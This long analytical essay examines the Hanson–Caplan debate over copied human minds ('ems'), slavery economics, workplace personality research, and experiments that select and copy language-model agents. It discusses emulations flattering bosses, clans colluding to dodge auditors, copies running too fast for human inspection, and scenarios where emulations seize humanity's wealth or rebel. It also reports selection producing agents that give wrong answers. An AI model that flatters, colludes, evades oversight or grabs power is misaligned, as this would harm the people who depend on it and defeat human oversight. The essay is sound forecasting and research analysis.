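Hanson also expects emulations to act like people today who gain power and keep it. He predicts that they will promote themselves more than we do, ask more directly for what they want, flatter their bosses more and criticise them less. Colleagues may be able to read the surface of one another's minds, while software hides their feelings from outsiders.

This is compatible with honesty in the sense of not stealing or breaking contracts. An accountant can keep accurate books and still tell the director that a foolish takeover is brilliant. But if the firm employs 10,000 copies of her, the director may mistake their identical praise for a consensus. The firm may keep copying her for years before the takeover fails. People outside the firm would have wanted someone inside to object.

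Favouritism could do more damage. A human manager who wants to appoint relatives soon runs out of qualified ones, but a John can fill an entire department with equally qualified Johns. Hanson expects members to trust their clan more than we trust our families, and even more than identical twins trust each other. He thinks clan nepotism will be a bigger problem than family nepotism is for us, and that emulations will need strong policies to suppress it. He expects it to make professional experts less reliable, so people will depend on them less.

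That also weakens the safeguards, because liability works only if auditors, police officers and judges are willing to find against a guilty clan, and most of them come from the same thousand clans as everyone else. If Johns hold 30% of accountancy jobs and firms assign auditors at random, another John will check 30% of the books that Johns keep. The loyalty that lets a clan supervise its members closely would also help it protect them. A rule could stop clans from auditing their own members, but it would not stop two clans from agreeing to overlook each other's offences. Hanson thinks shifting coalitions of clans may dominate the politics of firms and cities.

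Humans would have to hope that such clans respected their property. *The Age of Em* suggests that emulations would leave humans alone for the same reasons people today rarely rob retirees, since theft on that scale would threaten the laws that protect everyone else's savings. In his review for Econlib, Caplan replies that emulations live so fast that small risks add up. If each generation of emulations has a 0.5% chance of seizing humanity's wealth, the chance over a hundred generations is about 40%, and he thinks that many generations could pass within one human year.

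Caplan's calculation treats the risk in each generation as independent. That assumption fits human generations better than clans, which can keep returning to the same saved states. Copies might leave humans alone for the whole era if the founders of the leading clans would never take what belongs to someone else, but humans could lose everything in the first generation if those founders would take it as soon as it was safe.

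## Caplan's objection: employers would copy the docile and enslave them

Bryan Caplan, Hanson's friend and colleague at George Mason University, argued in a series of blog posts in 2016 that humans would own emulations outright and would copy people who gave them no trouble. Hanson, by contrast, describes more independent emulations, which sign contracts, own shares and might one day rob humanity.

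In the first post, Caplan asked why owners would not mostly copy the most "robot-like" people, "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". Hanson complained that he could find no argument for this in the economics of slavery, and in July Caplan set one out in five steps:

1. Most people would not see emulations as human, so the law would not either.
2. Humans would at first control which brains they copy and how the copies live. Without moral or legal barriers, self-interest would guide them, and slavery would be an option.
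3. Morals and law aside, the only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is uncertainty about what they can do, especially if owners can choose docile workers to begin with.
4. Copying removes the uncertainty. An owner can give a few dozen copies life-or-death reasons to excel, see what they achieve, and then demand as much from all the others on pain of torture.
5. Control would not loosen later. Kindness would cost more as the number of emulations grew, and workers bred for docility would be no more likely to organise a rebellion than farm animals are.

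He concluded that a large majority of emulations would effectively be slaves "with little human personality".

Caplan based the first step on the idea that empathy evolved to help humans cooperate with one another, so we feel only a little of it for other mammals. He expected us to feel even less for emulations. Caplan (2016) guessed that we would treat them much as we treat characters in video games, and pointed to episodes of *The Twilight Zone* in which people's attitudes change as soon as they learn that somebody is a machine. A reader replied with a short story whose human character feels intense guilt after hurting a robot that shrieks and bleeds. Neither the episodes nor the story is much evidence of what voters would do about software that could write to them and beg for its life.

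Docile slaves save their owner money, because defiant ones require guards and punishments. Caplan notes that slaveholders sent rebellious slaves to "breakers" to make them submit. A buyer of emulations could choose someone who never needed breaking. Caplan would welcome this outcome because he doubts that emulations would be conscious. In his view, humans would be rich and safe, and nobody would suffer. Anyone who thinks that a working copy of a mind can feel pain should find the same forecast appalling.

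### Who would agree to be scanned

The first scans would destroy the brain, so buyers could not just pick a docile person and take a copy. Hanson argues in *Caplan Debate Status* that either the first people scanned expect their copies to be treated decently, or somebody kills them against their will. He adds in *The Future of Slavery* that those who volunteered would be high earners in a world that forbids slavery.

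This is a good reply about the first copies but not about later ones. Hanson concedes that if the law came to allow slavery, copies of a single productive captive could fill a whole slave sector. A volunteer's expectations when scanned do not bind whoever later buys or steals the file. Some volunteers might not mind. One of Caplan's readers suggested copying people who enjoy serving others, since such people surely exist and buyers would need to find only a few.

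In qntm's short story *Lena* (2021), a man loses control of his own brain scan. The story is written as an encyclopedia article about the first working copy of a human brain, made from a young researcher when he was still excited about the experiment. His copies therefore wake up willing to help, while most other people's wake up in panic. Users put his copies to work in vast numbers, long after he has come to wish they could all be deleted.

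### What the history of slavery shows

Hanson also argued that slavery has been uncommon. Foragers did not keep slaves, and about 0.3% of people are in slavery today, mostly through debt. Where slavery was common, owners relied on pain for work such as rowing galleys, digging silver and picking cotton. But slaves whose work needed judgement or a pleasant manner, or who could easily sabotage it, usually had more freedom and might keep some of what they earned. Some owners in southern US cities let slaves find their own work in return for a fixed payment or a percentage of their earnings, an arrangement close to ordinary debt. Hanson expects most emulations to have complex jobs, for which an employer would do as well with a debtor as with a slave.

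The economic historian Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, found several mistakes in this survey. Hanson had estimated that slaves made up about 10% of the population of the US South, but the true share ran from at least 25% in Tennessee to 57% in South Carolina. Hanson had also counted indentured servants as temporary slaves, which Hansen says no historian he knows of would do. Hanson had suggested that poor credit markets might explain why owners did not turn slaves into debtors, although historians have described well-developed credit markets for buying slaves. Hanson had also written that white men fathered only 1–2% of slave babies, but when Black interviewers questioned former slaves, as many as 10% said that their father was white.

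The mistake about population matters most here. Where the law allowed slavery and the crops suited it, slaves could become the majority of a state's population. But even the correct figures are a poor guide to emulations, because the supply of human slaves was limited. Most were captives of war, and Hanson notes that through most of history interest rates were too high for raising slaves from birth to be profitable. Copying removes that limit, as Hanson accepts. He says the outcome would depend on which jobs slaves do better than free workers.

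Slavery can also be profitable for the owner even when it is wasteful for society. According to Econlib, economic historians debated slavery's profitability after a 1958 article by Conrad and Meyer, and have since agreed that slaves were profitable for the average owner in the US South. In *One Giant Leap* (2023), Hornbeck and Logan also count the costs to the enslaved, and estimate that emancipation raised American productivity by 35%. An owner who does not bear those costs has no reason to consider them.

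A slave owner does consider how much a free worker would charge. Caplan explains in teaching notes on Econlib (2012) that slaves fetched a price because free workers earned more than subsistence and a slave's owner could keep the difference. Hanson uses the same reasoning in *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* to warn that minimum wages or limits on copying would make it more tempting to enslave emulations. He quotes the economist Paul Krugman on Russian serfdom, which landowners imposed mainly in the sixteenth century, when the opening of the steppe made labour scarce and would otherwise have raised wages. In crowded western Europe, where free labour was cheap, serfdom had died out by 1300. If emulations earn little more than their upkeep, owners would gain little by enslaving them.

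Suppose again that a machine costs $18,000 a year. If free emulations earn 50% more than that, an owner gains $9,000 a year from each slave. A supervisor also needs a machine, so one supervisor for every two slaves would use up the whole gain. If free emulations earn only 1% more, the gain is $180 per slave, and one supervisor for every hundred slaves would cancel it.

These calculations assume that a slave produces as much as a free worker. If fear raised output by a fifth, the owner would gain about another $3,600 from each slave even at the lower wage, and could undercut employers of free workers. Low wages protect emulations from slavery only if fear does not make people much more productive.

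### Whether fear makes people productive

Hanson cited research on motivating workers, which suggests that threats of pain help only with the most routine physical labour. Caplan answered that this research covers people who can quit. He thinks terror works even for complex tasks when people cannot quit, and gave the example of the Soviet nuclear programme, where Stalin's top scientists worked in fear of execution and quickly built him a bomb. Hanson replied that Soviet and Nazi slaves were not known for their productivity. Caplan agreed, but said the labour camps existed to crush enemies rather than to produce things. Hanson then asked who would expect torture to make the world's few hundred most productive people more productive in the long run. Caplan said he would expect it to if they could not quit.

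The nuclear scientists are a weak example because Soviet spies had supplied details of the American bomb and the state rewarded success generously, so it is hard to tell how much fear contributed. They are also poor evidence that employers would choose the docile, since Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, became the country's best-known dissident.

Caplan's better argument is about information. An owner who does not know what each slave can do has to guess at a quota, and a harsh guess is expensive. If he executes everyone below the 90th percentile, he loses nine slaves out of ten. This is why owners often added rewards to punishments. Copies of one person differ much less in ability, so nearly all of them could meet a demanding quota.

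This works for jobs that stay the same, such as checking standard contracts. For other jobs, a trial shows only what a copy could do at the time. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's five steps, added that humans would struggle to monitor emulations at all. An emulation running a thousand times faster than a human lives through almost three years between daily inspections, and McCluskey compares such workers to the crews of the longest sea voyages a few centuries ago. Top managers might run so fast that they worked for millennia between inspections. The owner could have other emulations monitor them, but would then have to rely on those emulations.

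Caplan's two predictions also weaken each other. If buyers find people who serve gladly, they have little reason to torture them. They need threats mainly for workers who are skilled but not docile, and those workers are the most likely to use an unwatched year to plan an escape.

### How much docility buyers would get

In *My Caplan Turing Test*, Hanson objects that buyers would value docility far above other qualities only if slaves rebelled often and did great damage. Docility is a poor fit for jobs that call for initiative, careful thought or persuasion. An owner would therefore face either rebellions or duller workers, and either would put the owner at a disadvantage against firms with free staff. Hanson found no data in his survey of slavery on how much buyers valued docility. Personality researchers class docility as part of passivity, which is associated mainly with neuroticism, and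 to some extent with agreeableness and low openness to new ideas. Of these traits, only agreeableness helps in most jobs.

But buyers could get a lot of docility without making it their main criterion. Suppose they still pick the best person in ten million, as in the earlier example, but give docility a fifth as much weight as productivity. If the two traits are unrelated, the people chosen average 5.3 standard deviations above the mean in productivity, instead of 5.4, and about 1.1 above it in docility. The typical one is then more docile than 86% of people today. If buyers weighted the traits equally, the average would be about 3.8 standard deviations above the mean on each, and fewer than one person in ten thousand is that docile.

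The result is very sensitive to the correlation between docility and productivity. If docile people tend to be slightly less productive, with a correlation of –0.2, the two effects in the first example cancel, and the people chosen are on average no more docile than anyone else. Neither Hanson nor Caplan estimated this correlation. If it is close to zero, Caplan is probably right that the people copied would be unusually docile, even if buyers care much more about skill.

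Docile emulations would still have personalities, and much of *The Age of Em* is about how people with personalities would live. Caplan (2016) wrote that at least 90% of the book's details would be wrong if owners copied robot-like people and enslaved them. Hanson challenged him to check five random pages, and Caplan drew them from three of the book's six parts. Hanson expected emulations to take comfort in knowing that their clan had planned most of the upsets in their lives. In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan replied that they would be upset mainly by doing a bad job for their owners. He saw no reason for them to form clans or disagree with one another, and he expected humans to own everything. He lowered his estimate to "only 80% wrong".

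In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson counted 23 passages that Caplan had commented on. He set aside two that he thought Caplan had misread, one where the dispute was about a word, and one on which Caplan had reached no verdict. Caplan rejected 12 of the remaining 19, or 63%. Six of those rejections assumed that emulations would be like robots, and not counting these six as rejections lowered the figure to 31%.

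Both men counted how often Caplan disagreed with the book, so their figures cannot show who was right about emulations. But one assumption about the character of the people copied accounts for half of his rejections, which shows how heavily such forecasts depend on what those people are like. The most productive people Hanson knew were nothing like robots, so he asked Caplan to name any real workers who fitted that description.

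### Dogs, wolves and foxes

Hanson and Caplan debated at the Soho Forum (2016), a debating series in New York, on 17 October. The resolution was that robots "will eventually dominate the world and eliminate human abilities to earn wages", with Hanson in favour and Caplan against. In *What Will Happen When the Robots Take Over?*, Skenazy (2016) reports that Hanson expected chief executives to want the most brilliant workers and therefore to end up copying cutthroats, who might eventually kill us too. Caplan asked why anyone would copy people who wanted to kill us. He said humans had already bred lovable dogs from fierce wolves and would do the same again.

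Caplan and Hanson spent part of their debate on the word "dominate". Caplan (2016) complained afterwards that Hanson used it in such a weak sense that tractors would already count as dominating farming. He also reported that Hanson had admitted to a 30% chance that emulations would exterminate humanity within a year of being created. Hanson replied in a comment that he had meant at most 30%. Equal numbers of audience members switched to each side.

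Caplan's comparison with dogs can be checked against a long experiment. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding foxes for tameness in Siberia. His colleague Lyudmila Trut, who continued the work after his death, described it in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). The experiment started with 30 males and 100 females, mostly from a fur farm. Researchers tested each pup repeatedly as it grew up by offering it food while trying to stroke it. They let only about 5% of the males and 20% of the females breed. They did not train the foxes and kept contact with people short, so that any change in temperament would be inherited.

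After ten generations, 18% of the pups belonged to the tamest class, which whimpered for attention and licked the researchers like dogs. The share rose to 35% after twenty generations and 70–80% by 1999, after 30 to 35 generations. The tame foxes also had lower levels of stress hormones, and more of them had white patches and curled tails, although nobody had selected for these traits.

Later critics questioned how much of this the experiment had produced. In *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2020), Lord, Larson, Coppinger and Karlsson traced the foxes to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where breeders had been raising foxes since the late nineteenth century. Old photographs show friendly foxes and white-patched ones long before Belyaev began. So the experiment did not tame wild foxes in a few decades, and some of the supposed side effects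 of tameness were already present in the stock. The tame line still became much tamer than the foxes it came from.

Caplan is therefore right that determined selection can make a population docile. Copying would do it faster than breeding, because a buyer who finds one suitable person needs no further generations. But breeding can go further. Each round of mating combines helpful genes from different parents, so it can produce animals tamer than any in the first generation, as happened when wolves became dogs over thousands of years. A buyer who copies living people can get nobody more docile than the most docile person available, who would still have opinions and a sense of humour. To get workers with hardly any personality, owners would have to edit minds as well as choose them.

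The foxes also didn't know what the researchers wanted, whereas a volunteer who knows that buyers want docility can fake it. Staged tests like those Shulman proposed would expose only some of the pretenders. Belyaev's team measured how a fox reacts to a friendly hand, which is very different from obeying an unwelcome order.

### Docile towards whom

An owner can trust a docile workforce, but everyone else's safety depends on the owner, because none of the workers would resist the owner.

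Suppose a firm needs the help of ten employees to commit a crime, and each has an even chance of refusing. If they are ten different people who decide independently, the chance that all ten agree to help is less than one in a thousand. If they are ten copies of one person, all started from the same saved state, they will probably make the same decision, so the chance is close to one in two. If the firm chose that person for docility, all ten will almost certainly agree. Honest owners have ordinary commercial reasons to prefer docile workers, much as customers may prefer an AI assistant that goes along with them, so the safeguard of independent refusal could disappear without anyone planning a crime.

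Slaveholders' writings show what people may do with power over others who cannot leave. In *Power Corrupts, Slavery Edition*, Hanson describes a collection of advice that owners in the American South wrote for one another in the nineteenth century. Much of the pain they inflicted seemed to enforce rules about clothes, bedtimes, visits and marriages, though Hanson had assumed its main purpose was to get more work out of people. Many of these rules had little to do with shirking, theft or escape. Overseers whom the owners did not control also did harm. Hanson thinks stronger competition should lead to fewer such rules if they are wasteful. But an owner of docile workers could enforce petty rules with almost no effort, and so could keep them without falling behind competitors.

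Docile workers may also obey the wrong person. Belyaev's tame foxes were friendly to people in general. Similarly, a copy that obeys whoever is in charge will obey a thief who steals its saved state or an officer who seizes the firm. An owner could look for people loyal to him alone, but this would make him more powerful without making anyone else safer.

McCluskey's point about speed makes this a problem for Caplan's forecast. If humans are too slow to supervise their emulations, they will have to leave most decisions to emulated managers, who need initiative to be useful. A few managers who are not docile could then direct millions of docile workers. Caplan thought humans would be safe because their workers would never organise a rebellion, but an ambitious manager could order the workers to rebel.

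## Today's labour market: does success select for honest or ruthless people?

Hanson thought firms would end up copying ruthless people, and Caplan thought they would copy docile ones. The nearest real evidence comes from working life, where firms promote and dismiss people according to their results, or what managers believe about their results. Psychologists have long studied how people who do well at work differ from those who do badly.

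According to a familiar argument, competition favours ruthless people. A ruthless person can do everything an equally skilled but scrupulous rival can, and can also lie, steal credit and break promises when that helps him. Because he has more options, he should never do worse than his rival, and over many contests he should come out ahead.

This argument leaves out how other people react. O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2012) point out in *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* that almost all jobs depend on cooperation. People help coworkers who help them, and in time they notice who takes without giving and protect themselves. The argument also assumes that ruthless people break the rules only when they benefit from it, which takes more self-control than many of them have.

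### Doing the job well

Conscientiousness predicts job performance better than any other personality trait. Conscientious people are hard-working, orderly, self-controlled, rule-abiding and responsible to others. *A century of research on conscientiousness at work* (Wilmot and Ones, 2019) combined 92 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier studies) with more than 1.1 million participants in total. More conscientious people did better on 98% of the 175 work-related variables studied. In the University of Toronto's *Being conscientious is one of the strongest predictors of success*, Wilmot says that conscientiousness also predicts an absence of misconduct "really well".

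Conscientiousness is consistently but weakly linked to job performance. Kepes and McDaniel (2015), in *The Validity of Conscientiousness Is Overestimated in the Prediction of Job Performance*, reanalysed the largest collection of data on the question and concluded that the usual estimates of the correlation are about 30%, or 0.06, too high, mainly because small effects tend to go unpublished. The true correlation would then be about 0.14 if the 30% is a share of the usual estimate, or about 0.20 if it is a share of the true value, so conscientiousness accounts for only 2–4% of the variation in performance. Wilmot and Ones found a weaker link in complex jobs. Conscientiousness helps most with conventional goals that take persistence, so it would probably spread faster among copied clerks than among copied inventors.

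Conscientious people are also prone to overwork. *Same Involvement, Different Reasons* distinguishes workaholism, in which people cannot stop working, from work engagement, in which they work hard because they find the work rewarding. Conscientiousness seems to contribute to both, so an employer who copied the people with the highest output could get workaholics as well as people who love their work.

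Hanson expected emulations to be workaholics, but enjoying twelve-hour days would help only the longer-lived copies, not one that runs for an hour.

The traits closest to ruthlessness are Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, which psychologists call the Dark Triad. Machiavellians manipulate people, think badly of them and put expediency above principle. Narcissists have an inflated view of themselves and want others to share it. People high in psychopathy are impulsive, feel little guilt and lack concern for other people and for rules. Workplace studies mostly measure mild forms of these traits, not clinical disorders.

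O'Boyle and colleagues pooled 245 samples with 43,907 participants and corrected the correlations for errors of measurement.

| Trait | Correlation with job performance | Correlation with misconduct at work |
|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | –0.07 | 0.25 |
| Narcissism | –0.03 | 0.43 |
| Psychopathy | –0.10 | 0.07 |

Together the three traits account for about 1% of the variation in performance and 28% of the variation in misconduct. So ruthless people do only slightly worse work on average. With a correlation of –0.10 between psychopathy and performance, about three in ten of the people copied would be more psychopathic than the average person today, even if owners copied only the most productive person in every ten million.

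These figures come from an unusual mix of jobs. Of the 146 samples that covered performance or misconduct, 60 came from law enforcement and only 11 from management. This may help explain why the table shows such a weak link between psychopathy and misconduct. O'Boyle and colleagues suggest that a psychopathic police officer might not steal or waste time online, but might provoke a suspect in order to have an excuse to use force. Questionnaires about workplace misconduct would often miss this because they mostly cover harm to the employer and colleagues. O'Boyle and colleagues also note that a criminal gang might regard a psychopath as a model employee.

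Newer research suggests that psychopathy does more damage to performance. *The Enemy Within One's Own Ranks* (Roth and Klehe, 2025) pooled 166 samples with 49,350 people and concluded that psychopathy "substantially" reduces task performance and helpfulness and increases misconduct. *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that most of the effect came from secondary psychopathy, which involves impulsiveness, hostility and unstable emotions. Primary psychopathy, which involves coldness, fearlessness and calculation, did less harm.

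This is less reassuring than it seems, because an owner who copied the best performers would mainly remove people who lose their temper and act on impulse. The share of cold, calculating people would fall much less, and they are better at waiting for a good opportunity.

Honesty shows more in whether people misbehave at work than in how well they do their tasks. *Personality and job performance* (Pletzer and Abrahams, 2025) reviews the main models of personality and reports that traits explain misconduct best, voluntary helpfulness less well, and performance on core tasks least. The HEXACO model, which includes a trait called honesty-humility, explains more than either the Dark Triad or the Big Five (the standard five-trait model of personality). An honesty questionnaire should therefore be more useful for keeping thieves out than for finding the best workers, and an owner who looks only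 at output has little reason to use one.

### Getting to the top

Getting a job is different from doing it well. Psychologists who study leadership separate *emergence*, whether other people see someone as a leader, from *effectiveness*, how well that person leads. Someone must also choose whom to copy, so a trait could spread because it impresses the people choosing, even if it doesn't improve the work.

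Narcissism is the clearest example. *Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis, found that narcissists are more likely to become leaders but are no more effective once they lead. Narcissists rated themselves as better leaders, but their bosses, colleagues and subordinates did not. Extraversion explained why they were more likely to become leaders. Narcissists tend to be outgoing and dominant, as people expect leaders to be.

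Experienced people can make this mistake too. Grijalva and colleagues cite an experiment in which managers held a discussion without an appointed leader while independent experts watched. The experts had at least 20 hours of training in rating people, but they still picked the narcissists as leaders.

Longer acquaintance helps people judge character. In a study by the psychologist Delroy Paulhus, groups met for discussions over several weeks. Members described the narcissists among them as confident and entertaining after the first meeting, but as hostile, arrogant and cold by the end.

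The evidence on psychopathy and leadership is similar but weaker. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) analysed 92 studies and found that people with psychopathic tendencies were somewhat more likely to become leaders. Credé's university, Iowa State (2018), reported that the link was weak and did not support newspaper claims that boardrooms are full of psychopaths. Landay and Harms, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, add that such leaders were slightly less effective and that their employees strongly disliked them.

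These averages combine different results for men and women. According to Medical Brief, men with stronger psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and were rated slightly more effective. Women with stronger tendencies were about as likely as other women to become leaders, but were rated less effective. The ratings came from bosses, colleagues, subordinates and the leaders themselves, so they partly measure what people will tolerate. According to Medical Xpress' *No, we're not all working for a bunch of psychopaths* (2018), Harms concluded that the men were "getting away with it". The researchers also say that abusive managers keep rising because their victims often find another job instead of reporting them.

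Agreeable people, who are warm, cooperative and considerate, seem to earn less than others. *Do Nice Guys—and Gals—Really Finish Last?* (Judge, Livingston and Hurst, 2012) found this in four studies, with a larger gap among men. Metro reported that less agreeable men earned 18% more, or about $9,972 a year, in data on about 10,000 workers over some twenty years. The University of Notre Dame reported that, in a sample of 1,692 people, men who scored very low on agreeableness earned $19,241 more than men who scored very high, after allowing for the kinds of jobs people had.

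The University of Notre Dame's article also describes a man who found a profitable deal, persuaded his boss to back it and brought in other investors. He wanted to run the new business, but his boss decided he was not the right person. The pay gap may partly reflect decisions like this one. It may also reflect what agreeable people want, since The Psychologist reports that they had less stress, more satisfying lives and stronger social networks. None of these figures shows that disagreeable men did better work.

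Conscientiousness may both help and hinder promotion. According to *Openness to Experience as a Predictor and Outcome of Upward Job Changes*, ambition and self-discipline help people move up, but a sense of duty may keep them with the same employer when there is a better job elsewhere.

Small advantages in promotion add up. If ruthless people make up 10% of a firm's junior staff and are 20% more likely than others to win each promotion, they will make up about 22% of those who climb five levels. Their share would more than double, but they would still be a minority, and most careers do not have many more levels to climb. Copying could continue for many more rounds, and after twenty, the same advantage in each round would bring ruthless people to about 81% of the copies.

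### What owners could learn from many copies

Copying could narrow the gap between doing well and getting picked, because an owner would no longer have to judge a worker by one career. Suppose half the variation in some measure of output comes from real ability and half from luck. For a single worker, the measure then has a correlation of 0.71 with ability. Averaging over ten copies raises the correlation to 0.95, and averaging over a hundred raises it to 0.995, which would leave the owner little need for interviews.

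But averaging removes only luck that differs from copy to copy. If a worker charms managers into giving her high ratings, all hundred copies will charm them too, and the average will be as inflated as a single rating. To avoid this, owners would have to measure the work itself, for example by having checkers count the errors in finished contracts without knowing who wrote them. Such measurement is easy enough for clerks but difficult for chief executives, whose decisions may take years to turn out well or badly.

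Short trials would especially favour narcissists, because their charm takes weeks to wear off. An owner who tries out a thousand candidates for a day each would see nearly all of them at their best. Colleagues would also have less time to become disillusioned with any one copy if copies were short-lived. Only colleagues who last longer than the copies could remember how earlier ones had behaved and warn one another about the clan.

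Copying by profit has a different weakness. Suppose two salespeople are equally skilled, but one is honest and the other misleads customers a little. The honest one makes the firm an average of $100 a day and the other makes $105. Luck makes each one's daily result vary, with a standard deviation of about $30. Over a month of 20 working days, the honest one will come out ahead about three times in ten, so the firm may never notice a difference. With 10,000 copies of each, the clan that misleads customers will come out ahead practically every day. An honest firm that correctly identifies its more profitable salespeople and copies them could therefore fill its sales department with deceivers.

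Large numbers of copies would also make the deception easier to detect. If each salesperson makes ten sales a day and one sale in a thousand leads to a complaint, a single deceiver will get two or three complaints a year, which could pass for bad luck. Ten thousand copies would produce about 100 complaints a day. The firm would see the pattern if it tracked complaints carefully, but it might not want to, and some victims never find out they were misled.

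The pay gap could favour agreeable people if employers choose whom to copy. If an agreeable man does the same work as a less agreeable colleague who earns 18% more, an employer can get that work about 15% more cheaply by copying the agreeable man. But if workers pay for their own copies out of their earnings, as in Hanson's 1994 scenario, the better-paid colleague can afford more of them, at least while wages stay well above running costs.

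### From ordinary workers to one in ten million

Even Wilmot and Ones's sample of 1.1 million participants has only about a one in ten chance of including anyone as rare as the people owners would most want to copy.

The link between conscientiousness and performance seems to weaken well before that extreme. Temple University (2026) describes a study in which In-Sue Oh and colleagues used machine learning to look for curved relationships between personality and performance among 1,190 employees of a pharmaceutical company. Temple University's *Revisiting the Nature and Strength of the Personality Job Performance Relations* reports that conscientiousness was again the strongest predictor, but that extremely high levels brought no further improvement. If that holds elsewhere, copying the most productive people would spread conscientiousness less than a straight-line calculation predicts.

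Curved relationships also complicate the forecast for ruthless traits. Grijalva and colleagues found that moderately narcissistic leaders were the most effective, and Landay and Harms suspect something similar is true of psychopathic tendencies, since a leader with no boldness may struggle to make hard decisions. If owners could identify the best leaders accurately, average narcissism among them might hardly change, but the most and least narcissistic people would both become rarer. The correlation of –0.03 in the table would not show this, because a relationship that rises and then falls can have a correlation close to zero.

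Correlations also don't show why people succeed. A manager who likes tidy, punctual staff may overrate their work, which would make conscientiousness look more productive than it is. Owners who measured output directly would then select for conscientiousness less strongly than the research suggests. But if a trait makes people more productive and they hide its harmful effects well, selection based on direct measurement would spread it faster.

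The findings also come from workplaces where laws, auditors and colleagues make misconduct risky. O'Boyle and colleagues note that Machiavellians have relatively successful careers, but that their success tends to fall as organisations become more structured. The first market for copied workers might have very little structure, since courts would not yet have decided who is liable for a copy's actions and customers would have little experience of any clan. Better rules could later remove manipulative people's advantage, but by then their copies might hold many of the jobs, including writing the rules.

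## Language-model agents: experiments in which the successful are copied

Most people can be promoted only a handful of times in a career, so we can learn little from studies of working life about what dozens of rounds of copying would do. Researchers need subjects they can duplicate, and since about 2023 they have used language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

Language models are a partial test of the forecasts about emulations. Developers train them largely on human writing, so they reproduce many human habits of cooperating, bargaining and deceiving. Anyone who has a model's file can copy it exactly, and companies already run more copies of the versions that do well and drop the others. But no model is a copy of an individual person. Each draws on the writing of millions of people and can play an honest or a dishonest character, depending on its instructions.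 In several of these experiments, all the agents (programs that act on someone's behalf) run on the same model and differ only in a few sentences of instructions. The results therefore can't show which human temperaments would spread, but they are better evidence of how the rule for copying affects what spreads.

Some researchers copy the successful agents and discard the rest, which changes how common each kind of agent is. Others train a single model on whatever has succeeded, which changes the model and therefore every copy later started from it.

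### Two markets for arithmetic

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) copied successful agents. In each of 25 rounds, they gave twenty agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) – (15306 × 43936). Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, mistakes were free, but agents paid 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. Whenever an agent went bankrupt, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable agents at random, had the model rewrite that agent's instructions with some variation, and started a new agent with the rewritten instructions. They ran each market ten times.

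The share of correct answers rose from 37% to 94% in the market that fined mistakes and fell from 37% to 10% in the market that charged for words. Claude gets such problems right mainly by writing out the steps, which was expensive in the second market. Agents in the first market ended up writing 443 tokens per answer on average. In the second, an agent that wrote that much would lose 343 units a round and go bankrupt in the third round. The instructions that survived there included "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word".

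None of the agents decided to cut corners, since they didn't know how the market paid, received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds. Selection for brevity reduced accuracy because brevity and inaccuracy had a correlation of 0.82 across all the agents. Correlations between human traits are usually much weaker, so the same amount of selection would have smaller side effects among people. Pilgrim and colleagues chose arithmetic because they already knew about this link, whereas a firm that copied its cheapest workers often wouldn't know which other traits it was copying.

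One line of agents could take over quickly. In eight of the ten runs of the market that charged for words, all twenty final agents descended from a single founder. In the market that fined mistakes, about five founders still had descendants at the end.

The researchers also ran a version without a market, in which they replaced two agents at random each round. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. This could be chance, since there were only ten runs, or the model may tend to make instructions more thorough whenever it rewrites them. If so, part of the improvement in the market that fined mistakes came from the rewriting, and it is fairer to compare that market's 94% with 67%. A copied mind might change in this way if its owner edited it before each use, but not if it were copied exactly.

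Pilgrim and colleagues wanted to bring evidence to a mostly theoretical dispute. Several writers have warned that AI systems could evolve out of control, while the philosopher Maarten Boudry argued in 2026 that they are "domesticated, not feral". The experiment supports part of each view. The researchers controlled every step, as a breeder does, and still got agents whose answers were nearly always wrong, because their rule for replacing agents ignored accuracy. Any customer who checked the answers could have stopped this, so the danger is greater in work that customers can't check.

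### Whether generosity spreads

Suzuki and Arita (2023) let personalities compete directly in an early experiment, *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior*. They gave each of 30 agents a one-sentence description of its character, such as "Open to team efforts, but self-interest frequently overrides collective goals", and used the language model Llama 2 to predict how someone of that character would play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players who cooperate earn 4 points each, and two who defect earn 1 each. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other nothing. Agents left offspring in proportion to their average score, and in 5% of cases the model reworded the offspring's description to make it slightly more cooperative or more selfish.

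Suzuki and Arita ran their experiment ten times, for 1,000 generations each. In the run they describe most fully, cooperation fell to about 20% of moves, climbed above 70%, collapsed to about 10% and then rose again. Agents with "thrill-seeker" in their descriptions averaged 4.01 points a round, barely more than two steady cooperators earn from each other. They exploited cooperative partners in 71% of rounds, so their score depended on having cooperators to exploit. Agents with "team-oriented" in their descriptions were exploited in 79% of rounds. Cooperation probably swings because exploiters spread while cooperators are common, then do badly once they mostly meet each other. If copied people behaved like this, no single personality would win for good, and the one that multiplied most would change over time.

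Vallinder and Hughes (2024) tested whether the outcome depends on the model in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*. Twelve agents each started with 10 units and met in pairs for twelve rounds. One member of each pair could give some of its units to the other, who received double the amount. Recipients were never paired to repay their donors directly, but donors could see what the recipient had given in the previous round and some of what earlier partners in the chain had given. After each game, the richer half survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores and wrote modified strategies for themselves. Vallinder and Hughes ran ten generations, five times for each of three models that are now well out of date.

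The rule for survival was the same each time, but the results differed widely. Agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more generous in three of the five runs. With GPT-4o, wealth declined over the generations in all five. Some runs with Gemini 1.5 Flash improved for a while and then crashed. Among the strategies that Vallinder and Hughes print, a Claude agent in the first generation opened by giving 40% of its units, and one in the tenth opened with 62%. For GPT-4o, the opening gift fell from 20% to 6%.

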